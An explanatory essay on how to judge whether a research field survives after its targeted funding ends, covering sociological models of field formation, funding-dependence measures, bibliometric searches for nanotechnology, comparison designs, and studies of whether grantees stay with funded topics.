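# How to measure whether a research field survives the end of its targeted funding

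## What it means for a field to outlast its funding

Field-building is the practice of creating or enlarging an area of research by paying people to work in it. Governments do this when they announce a national programme on a topic, and foundations do it when they fund fellowships, workshops and professorships on a problem they think universities neglect. Most such programmes eventually end, and the researchers then have to find other support, change topic or leave research. Evidence can show whether anything lasting remains, provided the terms are clear.

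A field here means a group of researchers who work on shared problems, cite and train one another, and are recognized as a group by their colleagues. A topic can flourish without a field, as the "small world" problem once did, which asks how many acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram on this problem. Milgram listed city planners, social psychologists, political scientists and historians among the people who had taken it up, and he hoped that no single discipline would claim it as private property.

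Targeted funding is research money that a funder reserves for a topic it has chosen. A field is self-sustaining if it can keep recruiting, publishing and training at a steady scale without the funder that created it. That scale may be much smaller than it was at the height of the programme. If a field had 1,000 active researchers during the programme and has held at 300 for the fifteen years since, with newcomers replacing those who leave, it has survived. If a field is doubling every four years on a single funder's grants, nobody yet knows whether it can survive without them.

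Survival is also distinct from scientific success. A programme can dissolve because it has solved its problem and little remains to do, while a group can persist for decades with modest results. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), the sociologist Scott Frickel says it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks ideas win when their champions organise support for them. If he is even partly right, a field's survival is weak evidence that its ideas are good.

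### Four outcomes

When targeted funding stops, a field may survive under its own name with support from a mix of ordinary competitive grants, university budgets, companies and other foundations. It may be absorbed, meaning that its work continues in other fields while its own name and institutions fade. A new patron may replace the old one. Or the field may shrink to a remnant with a few laboratories, perhaps a journal, and too few recruits to replace retirees.

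A field that survives the loss of its first funder may have varied support or may depend on a new patron. Funding dependence, the share of a field's work that the original funder pays for, falls to zero in both cases. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. If a new patron pays 80 percent of a field's costs and four others pay 5 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.65, so the effective number is about 1.5. Five funders paying 20 percent each give an effective number of 5. The field with the dominant patron meets the definition of self-sustaining because it has outlasted its original funding, but it is about as exposed to one organisation's decisions as it was before.

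Absorption, in which a field's work continues inside other fields, is the hardest outcome to classify, partly because it looks like decline from outside. The field's name disappears from paper titles, its conference ends, and its centres close or change their names. A search for the old keyword will return fewer papers each year whether the work has stopped or has moved into chemistry or medicine and adopted their terms.

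Better searching would also not settle whether a field ever formed. Suppose that physicists and chemists took money for a new topic, published under its name for ten years, and then went back to publishing as physicists and chemists. A field may have formed and been absorbed by its neighbours, or the researchers may only have been relabelling, which means describing existing work in a funder's vocabulary without changing the work. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to know what the researchers did before the money came, and whether they brought back methods or questions that their old fields would not otherwise have had.

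Whether a field's absorption into other fields counts as success depends on the funder's original aims. If the aim was to develop a set of instruments, the funder may reasonably count absorption as success, since the best result is that every laboratory uses them and nobody thinks of them as a speciality. Milgram hoped for something similar with the small-world problem, because he feared that a discipline that owned the problem would shut out insights from others. If the funder wanted a standing community to watch over a neglected problem, absorption can be a failure. Absorbed researchers answer to the host field's hiring committees and reviewers, and their interest in the original problem lasts only as long as the host field shares it.

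### How a topic becomes a specialty

Sociologists of science have studied how fields begin more than how they end, but in studying beginnings they have identified what a field needs to sustain itself.

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that the ideas needed for experimental psychology had been available for some time in several countries, but that a discipline grew only where people saw in those ideas the chance of a new occupational role. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, moved into philosophy, where chairs were easier to get, and applied the methods of physiology to philosophical questions. In 1879 he founded the first continuously operating psychological laboratory, at Leipzig. Ben-David and Collins called this combination of roles "role hybridization" and dated the discipline's "take-off into sustained growth" from Wundt's change of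 role.

The historian Mitchell Ash disputed this account. Ash's *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980) reports what became of the seventeen assistants Wundt had employed by 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad. Only three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities, and the rest apparently did not go into psychology. The thirteen scholars who wrote their *Habilitation* with Wundt, the second thesis that qualified a German academic to teach, did a little better, with six finding positions elsewhere in Germany. By Ash's count, Carl Stumpf's institute in Berlin produced eleven psychologists in twenty-seven years. Friedrich Schumann spent nearly twenty years as an assistant there and in Göttingen, and for much of that time he needed a stipend on top of his salary.

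Ash also doubted that the explanation extends beyond Wundt. His figures seriously weaken the claim that psychology took off, at least within Germany, though several of Wundt's American students went home and set up laboratories like his. But the figures don't challenge the underlying criterion, because both sides judged the discipline by its posts. Ben-David and Collins thought psychology was established because it offered a new role, while Ash thought it was barely established because so few people could get a permanent job in that role.

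Nicholas Mullins put more weight on training in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), which follows the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria and whose work fed into molecular biology. The group started very small. Its founder, Max Delbrück, had no biology students at Vanderbilt University and made one recruit there, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). When he met Salvador Luria at the end of 1940, the two were probably the only people interested in phage from the point of view of molecular biology, Luria later recalled.

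In 1945 Delbrück organised a course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York to draw researchers into the field. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, credits it with a large part in shaping molecular biology. According to the popular history *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, virtually every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey. That is a strong claim, and other groups also contributed to the discipline, but it is fairly clear that Delbrück and his colleagues recruited through teaching.

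From this case Mullins built a four-stage model, which Harvey (2012) details in *Social Research Glossary*. At first a few scientists share a new way of seeing a problem and may not even know one another. A network follows, in which pairs and threes correspond, work together and take on students. The third stage is a cluster, typically three or more researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, at one or a few institutions, with a name that outsiders recognise. Mullins considered a cluster still vulnerable because it rests on personal ties of co-authorship and conversation, and people come and go quickly, even though it looks like a field and its members often believe it is one. Most groups never reach the final stage, a specialty, which requires a "regular process for training and recruitment into roles" that institutions define as belonging to it.

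Harvey finds the model thinly supported beyond the phage case, since Mullins backed its general form with only a few unsystematic illustrations. Harvey also notes that Mullins held that a group needs a training centre, an organiser and access to cash, but did not examine how the cash is distributed. The model therefore does not account for a funder who assembles a cluster on purpose, pays for all its ties at once and then leaves.

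The phage group also shows how hard it can be to judge whether an absorbed field has survived. The group no longer exists under its own name, but its students and methods have lived on as well as those of almost any group, because they went into a discipline far larger than the study of phage.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) tries to explain new fields in the way that sociologists explain political movements. It defines a scientific movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists. It proposes that movements are more likely to arise when high-status scholars have a grievance against the prevailing ideas. They are more likely to succeed when they can get resources such as jobs and funding, when they have places to meet potential recruits (laboratories, conferences, research retreats, university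 departments), and when they present their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to win over. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's published notes on the article, members must also eventually hold secure academic posts if the movement is to succeed, and Frickel and Gross left the outcomes between total success and total failure for later research. Absorption is one of those intermediate outcomes.

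Frickel and Gross also hold that movements last only for a finite time. This need not alarm field-builders, because a group with regular posts and students has less need of manifestos and recruiting drives, and its excitement may fade just as its position becomes secure. In Mullins's account, groups similarly lose community spirit when they become specialties.

Calling these propositions a "general theory" is generous. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, objects that Frickel and Gross generalise about favourable conditions but say very little about how particular institutions and funding sources worked in particular cases. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies cannot produce general knowledge, and that he wanted comparative work on how movements rise and decline over long periods.

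### Why recruitment, posts and training outweigh papers

None of these accounts deals with a field that a funder set out to create, so applying their lesson to such fields is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because simple arithmetic also supports it. People leave every field each year, and a field that does not replace them will disappear however much its current members publish.

A field of 400 researchers that loses 5 percent of them each year needs 20 recruits a year to stay the same size. If targeted funding pays for 15 of those entry posts and then ends, leaving 5 recruits a year, the field will eventually shrink to 100 people, because 5 percent of 100 is 5. After *t* years it will have 100 + 300 × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup> researchers, or about 357 after three years and 280 after ten. If everyone publishes at the same rate as before, the annual number of papers will fall by only 11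 percent in the first three years, so an evaluator who counted papers at that point would report a healthy field even though recruitment had fallen by three quarters as soon as the funding ended.

Paper counts can also exaggerate a field's decline. If much of the output was existing work relabelled in the funder's terms, researchers drop those terms when the funding ends, and the count collapses even though hardly any of them have changed what they do.

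Recruitment figures can also mislead, because a programme can attract students without creating careers for them in the field. Synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living cells, has a student competition that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. Kastenhofer and Molyneux-Hodgson (2021), in *Community and Identity in Contemporary Technosciences*, report that around 6,000 people attend each year, most of them university students, who work in teams to design and build biological systems. The organisers present the competition as instrumental in building the discipline, but sociologists have not settled how to interpret it. In Mullins's terms, it supplies recruitment and some training, and the test is how many of those students later find jobs meant for synthetic biologists.

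Counting permanent posts can also mislead. A professor may stay for thirty years after the last student has lost interest, or keep the chair and change topic. It is more revealing to see whether the university hires someone in the same field when the professor leaves or gives the money to something else. Such vacancies are rare and the records are scattered across universities, which is the main reason evaluators fall back on papers, where the data are easy to get and go back decades. Papers are useful evidence of what people work on and with whom, but poor evidence of whether anyone will be doing that work in twenty years.

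### Three fields

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The US government has funded it as a named topic since fiscal year 2001 through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the spending of many federal agencies.

Neuroscience tool-building is the development of instruments and methods for recording, mapping and altering the activity of brain cells. Its main source of targeted funding in the United States is the BRAIN Initiative. President Obama announced the initiative in 2013, and the National Institutes of Health and other federal agencies have funded it since 2014.

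AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Philanthropists have funded it on a substantial scale since 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for a first round of grants and the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added its own money. Philanthropic funding continues today.

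## Dating the end of the funding, bounding the field and choosing a comparison

To judge whether a field has outlasted its funding, an evaluator has to decide when the money ended, which papers belong to the field, and what would probably have happened to the field anyway. Any of these decisions can reverse the conclusion, so the evaluator should make them, and ideally publish them, before looking at the results.

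### Dating the end

Dating the end of the funding starts with the funder's spending on the topic in each year, adjusted for inflation. If a budget stays at $100 million for ten years while prices rise by 3 percent a year, it buys about a quarter less by the end, so a programme can shrink without anyone announcing a cut. A price index for research, where one exists, is better than one for consumer goods, because laboratories spend most of their money on people. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that the median US biomedical laboratory with a single main grant spent $17,100 a month, while the median monthly payroll was $13,900.

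Laboratories keep spending for years after a funder makes its last award. The R01, the standard US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for an independent laboratory, runs for four or five years. Tham found that spending on these grants rises in the first year, holds steady, and falls in the last. Grantees can often take an extra year to spend the money. If a funder makes its last five-year awards in 2015, the laboratories will therefore keep spending until 2020 or 2021.

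Papers then follow after a publication lag, the time a change in funding takes to affect published output, which is often two to three years. In this example, the loss would appear in paper counts between about 2022 and 2024. Steady output in 2019 would show only that the laboratories still had grant money.

If the funding stopped abruptly, the evaluator needs only one end date. If it tapered over years, the evaluator should use at least two, such as the year spending fell below half its peak and the year it reached zero, and check that the verdict is the same for both.

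Funding for different parts of a programme can also end at different times. Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, note that funding had ended for most of the multidisciplinary nanotechnology centres in the United States, yet the president's budget for 2019 still requested $1.4 billion for nanotechnology, 5 percent less than the estimate for 2018. A study of the centres could therefore treat the funding as mostly over, while a study of American nanotechnology as a whole could not.

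A funder may instead merge a programme into its general budget. The end date is hardest to establish in this case, because the programme's budget line drops to zero while the funder may still be paying many of the same researchers. The evaluator has to search the funder's general awards for the topic and find out how the researchers won them. If their proposals competed against proposals on other subjects, that is good evidence that the field can survive without reserved money. If the funder quietly sets aside a share for them, the targeted funding hasn't ended.

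### Measuring dependence on the funder

Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, and these acknowledgements are the easiest evidence to collect of how much a field depends on its funding. Some funders match papers to grants themselves. For example, the NIH's public ExPORTER database links its grants to the papers that cite them.

Acknowledgements rarely include amounts, so a paper that acknowledges a funder for a travel grant looks the same as one that cost the funder $2 million. Suppose 120 of the 200 papers a field published last year acknowledge the programme, and 50 of those acknowledge no other funder. The field's dependence on the programme is then between 25 and 60 percent. Dividing each paper equally among its listed funders gives a single figure in that range, but equal division is only a convention. Authors also seldom acknowledge their own university for their salaries,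 which makes outside funders look more important than they are.

The same data yield the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. If four funders have shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.42, so the effective number is about 2.4. The field's support is roughly as concentrated as if two or three funders split the cost evenly.

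The effective number of funders can be very misleading just after a funder leaves. If the funder with 60 percent withdraws and nobody replaces it, the remaining shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the effective number rises to about 2.7, even though the field has lost more than half its money. An evaluator should always report this number alongside total spending.

How the money is spread across laboratories also matters. If every laboratory in a field draws half its budget from a programme, each still has the other half when the programme ends. If half the laboratories draw their whole budget from it and the rest draw nothing, the field's average dependence is the same, but half the laboratories may close.

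### How laboratories react when a grant lapses

Tham's main results support this concern. When an R01 expires, its holder can apply to renew it, but the NIH sometimes approves the renewal late. Tham used payment records from 31 American universities to compare laboratories whose new money arrived within 30 days with the little over a fifth that waited longer.

From three months before their grant expired to twelve months after, laboratories with only one R01 spent 52 percent less than laboratories with continuous funding, and 96 percent less at the lowest point. They took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending stable, but in the month after expiry they paid about 22 percent fewer people, compared with 87 percent fewer in laboratories with only one.

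The effect on junior staff lasted longer than the effect on spending. A year after the grant expired, postgraduate researchers from single-grant laboratories whose funding had been delayed were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll, and graduate students were 6 points less likely. Universities may have paid some of them from internal funds or teaching budgets, but Tham could not observe those payments.

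Tham then looked for an effect on publications, using more than 22,000 renewals from a larger dataset, and could not detect one. Perhaps the gaps did little harm to research because scientists used the time to write or universities covered the shortfall. But Tham also points out that papers are a coarse measure and that variable publication lags can spread an effect over several years, making it too small to detect.

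A later study, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), makes the benign explanation less likely. It found that money from universities and other sources could not make up for a lapsed R01 in single-grant laboratories, which could not pay their staff. People in the affected laboratories became 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely not to be working in the United States. About half of those not working in the United States appear to have left the country permanently, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. The study also found larger effects on postdocs and graduate students than on other staff.

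These were temporary gaps, and the NIH renewed every grant that Tham studied. Closing a programme permanently should do more damage, though its researchers usually get more warning. Still, researchers in a funding gap rarely know whether the money will come back, so their behaviour is a reasonable guide to the first months after a permanent end. An evaluator who wants an early signal should therefore look at payrolls and trainees in the first year, since publications may not show an effect until much later.

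### Drawing the field's boundary

An evaluator can collect a field's papers by searching for keywords, by taking everything in chosen journals, or by starting from a core set of papers and adding those that they cite or that cite them. Any such method can be judged by its recall, which is the share of the field's papers that it finds, and its precision, which is the share of the papers it finds that belong to the field. Nearly every change that raises one lowers the other.

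Nanotechnology is a good example because several groups have tried to count its papers. Porter, Youtie and colleagues (2007), in *Refining search terms for nanotechnology*, started with every paper containing a word that begins with "nano" and added seven further groups of terms, such as "quantum dot" and "self-assembly". Some of these terms counted only if a word such as "film" or "polymer" also appeared. The team consulted about 45 nanoscientists, of whom 19 gave substantive replies, and kept a term if they judged that at least 70 percent of the papers it returned belonged to the field. They then removed papers that matched by accident, including studies of nanoplankton, papers that mentioned only nanoseconds, and papers on sodium nitrite, whose formula is NaNO<sub>2</sub>.

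The table gives counts from this work and the later update by Wang and colleagues. All the counts come from the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals.

| Source | Years | Method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | 2005 | Words beginning with "nano" | 39,101 |
| Porter and colleagues | 2005 | All eight groups of terms, before removing accidental matches | 61,479 |
| Porter and colleagues | 1999–2003 | Earlier query by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute | 74,806 |
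| Porter and colleagues | 1999–2003 | Their own query | 157,865 |
| Porter and colleagues | 1999–2003 | Another team's query, combining keywords and citations | 168,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1991–2017 | Journals and other sources in the index's nanotechnology category | 0.48 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 1991–2017 | Words beginning with "nano" | 1.51 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 1991–2017 | All nine groups of terms and journals, before cleaning | 2.31 million |

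Even queries that return similar totals can return different papers. Porter and colleagues compared two earlier queries that each found about 45,000 papers for 2005, but only 32,454 papers appeared in both. They also estimated that a strict definition, limited to building things up from individual molecules, might leave about 500 papers for that year, while a definition covering every novel property at the nanoscale might multiply the count by ten or a hundred. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "right" formulation.

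Growth rates and rankings depend less on the choice of search query than totals do. Porter and colleagues found that their count and a rival team's both doubled between 2000 and 2005. *Nanotechnology Publications and Patents*, a review of search strategies, found that four of them produced very similar lists of the ten leading subject areas. This agreement is reassuring for a growing field, but it may well not last after the funding ends. Researchers may then drop the funder's vocabulary, and counts from queries that rely on it will fall faster than counts from queries that use technical terms.

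Keyword lists also go out of date, which can make a field seem to shrink when its researchers have only moved on to new materials with new names. Wang and colleagues considered about 135 candidate terms, added some 35 terms and variants, and applied the longer list to every year since 1991. This avoids a break in the series, but adding terms because they have recently taken off biases the trend upwards. The bias is probably small here, because the new terms added less than 10 percent to the count in three of the main groups. The choice of terms still rested on judgement. Wang and colleagues usually read twenty abstracts per candidate, and one author, who has long tracked nanotechnology but is not a nanotechnology researcher, did most of the rating. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* raises the same concern about keyword searches in general, because their reliability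 depends on the experts who pick the words.

Defining a field as everything published in a set of journals avoids arguments about which words identify it, but detects absorption into other fields poorly. Wang and colleagues found 11,474 nanotechnology papers in food science with their full search and only 603 with the index's nanotechnology category. If a field's researchers all moved into food science and medicine, a count based on specialist journals would make the field appear to be dying. The set of journals also changes. The index's nanotechnology category grew from 27 journals in 2005 to 92 in 2017, so part of any growth in its paper count over that period comes from the added journals.

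Citation expansion can catch papers that use none of the expected words, but it takes a lot of work and is hard to replicate, and the core literature keeps changing. It also makes the reasoning circular if the evaluator later asks whether the field's papers still cite one another, because the papers were included for citing or being cited.

The most practical approach is to fix a narrow query and a broad one in advance and report both. The evaluator should also divide each count by the number of papers in the whole database, because databases keep adding sources and a rising count might only reflect that growth. A field whose share holds steady after its funding ends is keeping pace with science as a whole. Porter and colleagues estimated, for example, that nanotechnology made up 2.7 percent of the Science Citation Index, part of the Web of Science, between 1990 and 2006, and 4.1 percent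 in 2005 and 2006.

### Relabelling as a measurement error

Relabelling distorts keyword counts in both directions. Suppose physicists and chemists publish 1,000 papers a year on thin films. A nanotechnology programme begins, and they add the word "nanoscale" to the abstracts of 300 of these papers. The programme also pays for 100 papers that nobody would otherwise have written. A keyword search shows 400 extra papers a year.

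When the programme ends, half of the new work stops, and the thin-film researchers, whose research never changed, drop the keyword from 250 of the relabelled papers. The field has lost 50 percent of what the programme created, but the keyword count falls by 300, which makes the loss look like 75 percent.

Porter and colleagues warned that researchers' own judgements of what counts as nanotechnology may be biased when funders favour the label. Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, studied the spread of terms beginning with "nano". They concluded that the growth in their use had real intellectual foundations, but that their data could not fully separate it from a response to policy or to wider social influences. Word counts alone probably never can, because a researcher who has only adopted a new word can write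 the same abstract as one who has taken up a new subject.

A partial check is to count the funder's word and the technical terms separately. In the 2005 data, 22,378 papers matched Porter and colleagues' other terms but contained no word beginning with "nano". If papers with the label decline after the funding ends while papers on quantum dots and self-assembly hold steady, the researchers have probably dropped the word and kept their subject. But about half of those 22,378 papers matched a group of microscopy terms, and many scientists use microscopes for work that has little to do with nanotechnology.

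In a better but slower check, the evaluator picks a sample of funded researchers, reads what they published in the five years before the programme, and compares the methods, materials and references with those of their funded papers. Researchers who were already doing the same work under another name do not count as recruits, or as losses when they return to the old name.

### Choosing a comparison

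The number of papers in a field may fall after its funding ends because the whole discipline is shrinking, a neighbouring subject has become more exciting, or the money is gone. A comparison group of similar researchers or topics that did not have the targeted money helps an evaluator separate these causes, but it cannot show whether the field has survived. If a field holds at 300 papers a year and keeps recruiting without its original funder, it is self-sustaining whatever happened to the comparison group.

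An evaluator can match funded researchers with others of similar age, discipline and publication record. Tham did something like this for the publication results, matching laboratory heads on age, gender and previous papers. Rejected applicants are a useful comparison group because they also wanted to work on the topic, although review panels tend to reject weaker proposals and some rejected applicants find money elsewhere. The evaluator can also compare the field with neighbouring topics in the same discipline that never had a programme. If no single topic resembles the field, a weighted average of several, called a synthetic control, may work. The evaluator sets the weights so that the average follows the field closely in the years before the funding ended, then uses its later path to estimate what the field would have done if the funding had not ended.

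The usual calculation is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the field's change. Suppose a field's output falls from 400 papers a year to 300 after its programme closes, a drop of 25 percent, while a comparison topic's output falls from 500 to 450 over the same years, a drop of 10 percent. The loss of funding is a possible explanation for only the 15-percentage-point difference. If the field had declined at the comparison topic's rate, it would still have 360 papers a year, so the shortfall is 60 papers.

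The answer depends on whether the evaluator compares percentages or numbers of papers. The field lost 100 papers and the comparison topic lost 50, a shortfall of 50 papers. Percentages usually make more sense when the two groups differ in size, since a larger topic is likely to lose more papers in a general decline. But the evaluator should choose one method in advance, because the two can give opposite results when the groups are very unequal in size.

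The comparison depends on the assumption that the field and the comparison group would have changed at the same rate if the funding had continued, which nobody can observe. The evaluator can check whether the two changed at similar rates in earlier years, and should distrust the result if they did not. This check is weak for a field that a programme built from almost nothing, because its growth in those years came from the funding that later ended.

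Researchers who move from the field into the comparison topic also distort the comparison, because their papers raise the topic's output. Suppose 20 of the comparison topic's 450 papers come from people who left the field when the money ended. Without those papers, the topic would have fallen to 430, a drop of 14 percent, and the unexplained part of the field's decline would be 11 percentage points instead of 15. This problem is often worst in the topic most similar to the field, because researchers are most likely to move there. The evaluator should trace where the field's former authors now publish and recalculate without their papers.

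Funders also choose when to close a programme, and may do so because the field is already declining or because the programme has achieved its aims. If the field was already declining, the comparison wrongly attributes that earlier decline to the loss of funding. Tham faced a similar difficulty, because the NIH may be quicker to renew laboratories it thinks are better, though the laboratories whose renewals were delayed had not been publishing less beforehand.

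Changes in the comparison group can also distort the comparison. In Tham's data, laboratories with late renewals seemed to fall behind three months before their grants expired, probably because laboratories with prompt renewals were already spending their new money, which the NIH allows up to 90 days early. Using other countries as a comparison can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that nanotechnology papers with American authors grew by 59 percent between 2007 and 2017, while the world's total more than doubled. American funding was declining for part of that time, but China was maintaining or increasing its own, so the gap between the two growth rates reflects both countries' policies.

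With one field and one comparison topic, an evaluator also cannot tell a 15-point gap from ordinary fluctuation. Repeating the calculation for, say, twenty topics that never lost a programme gives some idea. If four of them show a gap of 15 points or more, the field's decline is unremarkable. If none does, the lost funding becomes a more plausible cause, provided that nothing else happened to the field at the same time. When no reasonable comparison exists, because the programme covered a whole discipline or every neighbouring topic had its own programme, it is better to report the field's own trend and leave the cause open.

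## Whether funded researchers stay with the topic

Funded researchers are the easiest part of a field to follow, because the funder has their names and their later papers are public. Topic retention is how much they continue to work on the funded topic after their grants end.

### Scoring a researcher's papers

An evaluator first sorts each researcher's papers into those from before, during and after the grant. The evaluator can then compare the papers with the call, the document in which the funder described what it wanted. Software compares the words in each paper's title and abstract with those in the call, giving rare words more weight, and scores how similar they are. If the scores rise during the grant and stay up afterwards, the researcher has probably stayed with the topic.

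The evaluator can instead assign every paper to one of several hundred topics, usually clusters of papers that cite one another, and compare how the researcher spread their output across those topics in two periods. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

S = Σ p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ p<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ q<sub>i</sub>²)

Here p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the shares of the researcher's papers on topic *i* in the two periods. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the periods have no topic in common.

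Suppose a chemist writes 80 percent of her papers on catalysts and 20 percent on polymers, and then wins a grant for battery research. During the grant, 20 percent of her papers are on catalysts and 80 percent on batteries. Afterwards, 60 percent are on catalysts, 20 percent on polymers and 20 percent on batteries. The cosine similarity between her earlier papers and those from the grant is 0.24, and between her earlier and later papers it is 0.95. A fifth of her papers are now on batteries, which she had never worked on before the grant, but the 0.95 suggests an almost complete return to her old work because cosine similarity gives most weight to a researcher's largest topics. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of papers on the funded topic, which here went from 0 percent before the grant to 80 percent during it and 20 percent afterwards.

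Because of publication lag, many papers that appear soon after a grant ends report work that the grant paid for. The evaluator can therefore start the "after" period later or leave out papers that credit the grant.

Researchers can also change a score based on wording by relabelling their work. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines how economists' working papers changed after the US government began screening grants for words connected with gender, race and the environment. It compares changes in the abstracts with changes in the full text, then checks whether each paper's central question was about one of those subjects. Among the papers with the highest density of flagged words, the full text changed in the same direction as the abstracts, though most of these estimates were imprecise. An evaluator could test for relabelling by applying the same two steps to a funder's favoured vocabulary.

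### Drift back after the grant

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied physicists, engineers and bioscientists with grants from two British research councils. They compared thematic grants, for which the council chose the topic, with responsive grants, for which researchers proposed their own. Only 900 of the 10,475 grants in the sample were thematic. An earlier version of the study, in Madsen (2021), *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, gives the details of the method. Madsen and Nielsen assigned papers to 868 topics, using a map built from citations among 20 million papers. They matched the two groups on seven characteristics, including citations, academic age and grant size, which left 5,184 grants.

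| Papers compared | Thematic grants, mean similarity | Responsive grants, mean similarity | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| Before and after the grant | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.021 |
| During and after the grant | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.037 |

Thematic grants moved researchers further from their earlier work, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. After the grants ended, the gap was a quarter as large, and in a second statistical model it was indistinguishable from zero. The chemist's example leaves open the possibility that many grantees kept the funded topic as a sideline. If they had, their later work should have covered a wider range of topics than that of researchers with responsive grants, but Madsen and Nielsen found almost no difference. That result isn't conclusive, because a sideline close to a researcher's main subject adds little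 to their measure of range.

Some of the drift back is probably an artefact of the design. The "during" papers are only those that researchers reported as products of the grant, while the "before" papers are everything they had published, and a single project is nearly always narrower than a career. Even researchers with responsive grants, who had chosen their own topics, seemed to leave their earlier work (0.66) and then return to it (0.75).

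The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026), avoided this problem by looking at everything that grantees published. It compared targeted programmes of the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation with the same funders' open grants, and found no clear evidence that targeted money led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but grantees' whole output changed gradually, and by about as much as under open funding. This fits the British results fairly well, since they also showed a difference in the papers from the grant but hardly any in the rest of the career.

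*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes the project behind this study. The project's data come from the two funders and a third, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and cover 100 targeted programmes with over 10,000 grants and 70 open programmes with over 80,000. The team measured how each researcher's tendency to publish on a topic changed after the award, and subtracted the change that was normal under open funding.

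RoRI's study gives funders a reason to doubt that a targeted grant will usually change a researcher's direction more than an open grant would. Its researchers write, however, that their findings do not suggest that targeted funding is ineffective. They compared it with open funding, not with no funding, so both kinds may have changed people's topics. They counted only publications, and some targeted programmes aim at patents or at work with companies and public bodies. They also stress that programmes called "targeted" vary widely in purpose and design, so an average may hide a few that had a strong effect.

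Evidence from the United States suggests that the effect of targeted funding on researchers is temporary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. In a post for a London School of Economics blog, the economist Kyle Myers described comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a standard NIH grant.

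Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic, using the distance between each competition's topic and the scientist's previous work, the money on offer, and whether the scientist applied. He concluded that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30 percent change in research direction, which is a common size of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. The figure depends on his model of how scientists weigh money against effort, and nobody has tested it with real offers of that size. Even so, it gives a plausible reason for the drift back. If scientists need a lot of money to change topic, most applicants will be people who already worked close to the new one, and the rest will have little reason to stay once the money stops.

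### Whether the grant or the call moves people

All this assumes that winning the money changes a researcher's topic. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, tested that assumption on calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Their working paper, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners. They scored how closely the titles and abstracts of each applicant's papers matched the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. They did the same for Swedish scientists who worked in the same areas but hadn't applied, matched the groups, and compared how much each group's scores had changed.

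Applicants moved towards the call by 0.12 of a standard deviation more than people who did not apply. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving from the 50th to about the 55th percentile if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The rejected applicants alone moved by almost exactly as much, and winners moved no further than they did (the estimated difference was –0.016). Winners also did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, as we would expect if they had written more on the topic but the average had hidden it because they also wrote more on everything else.

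Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts which they pursue with or without the grant. The applicants may also have applied because they were already moving towards the topic. In the published version, Mancuso and Broström concede that they have not fully separated these explanations. I find the second at least as plausible, because scientists often apply for money to do what they already intend to do.

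 They may also have found the money elsewhere.

If the call did move the rejected applicants, comparing funded researchers with them would show no effect, even though the programme had moved both groups. Mancuso and Broström could see the shift only because they also had data on scientists who never applied, and evaluators should try to include both comparison groups.

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found a result more favourable to funders in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*. They compared scientists who had clean-energy grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with matched controls. After the award, the grantees' work shifted further toward the topic of the grant than the controls' work did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which deliberately tries to bring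 new scientists into clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

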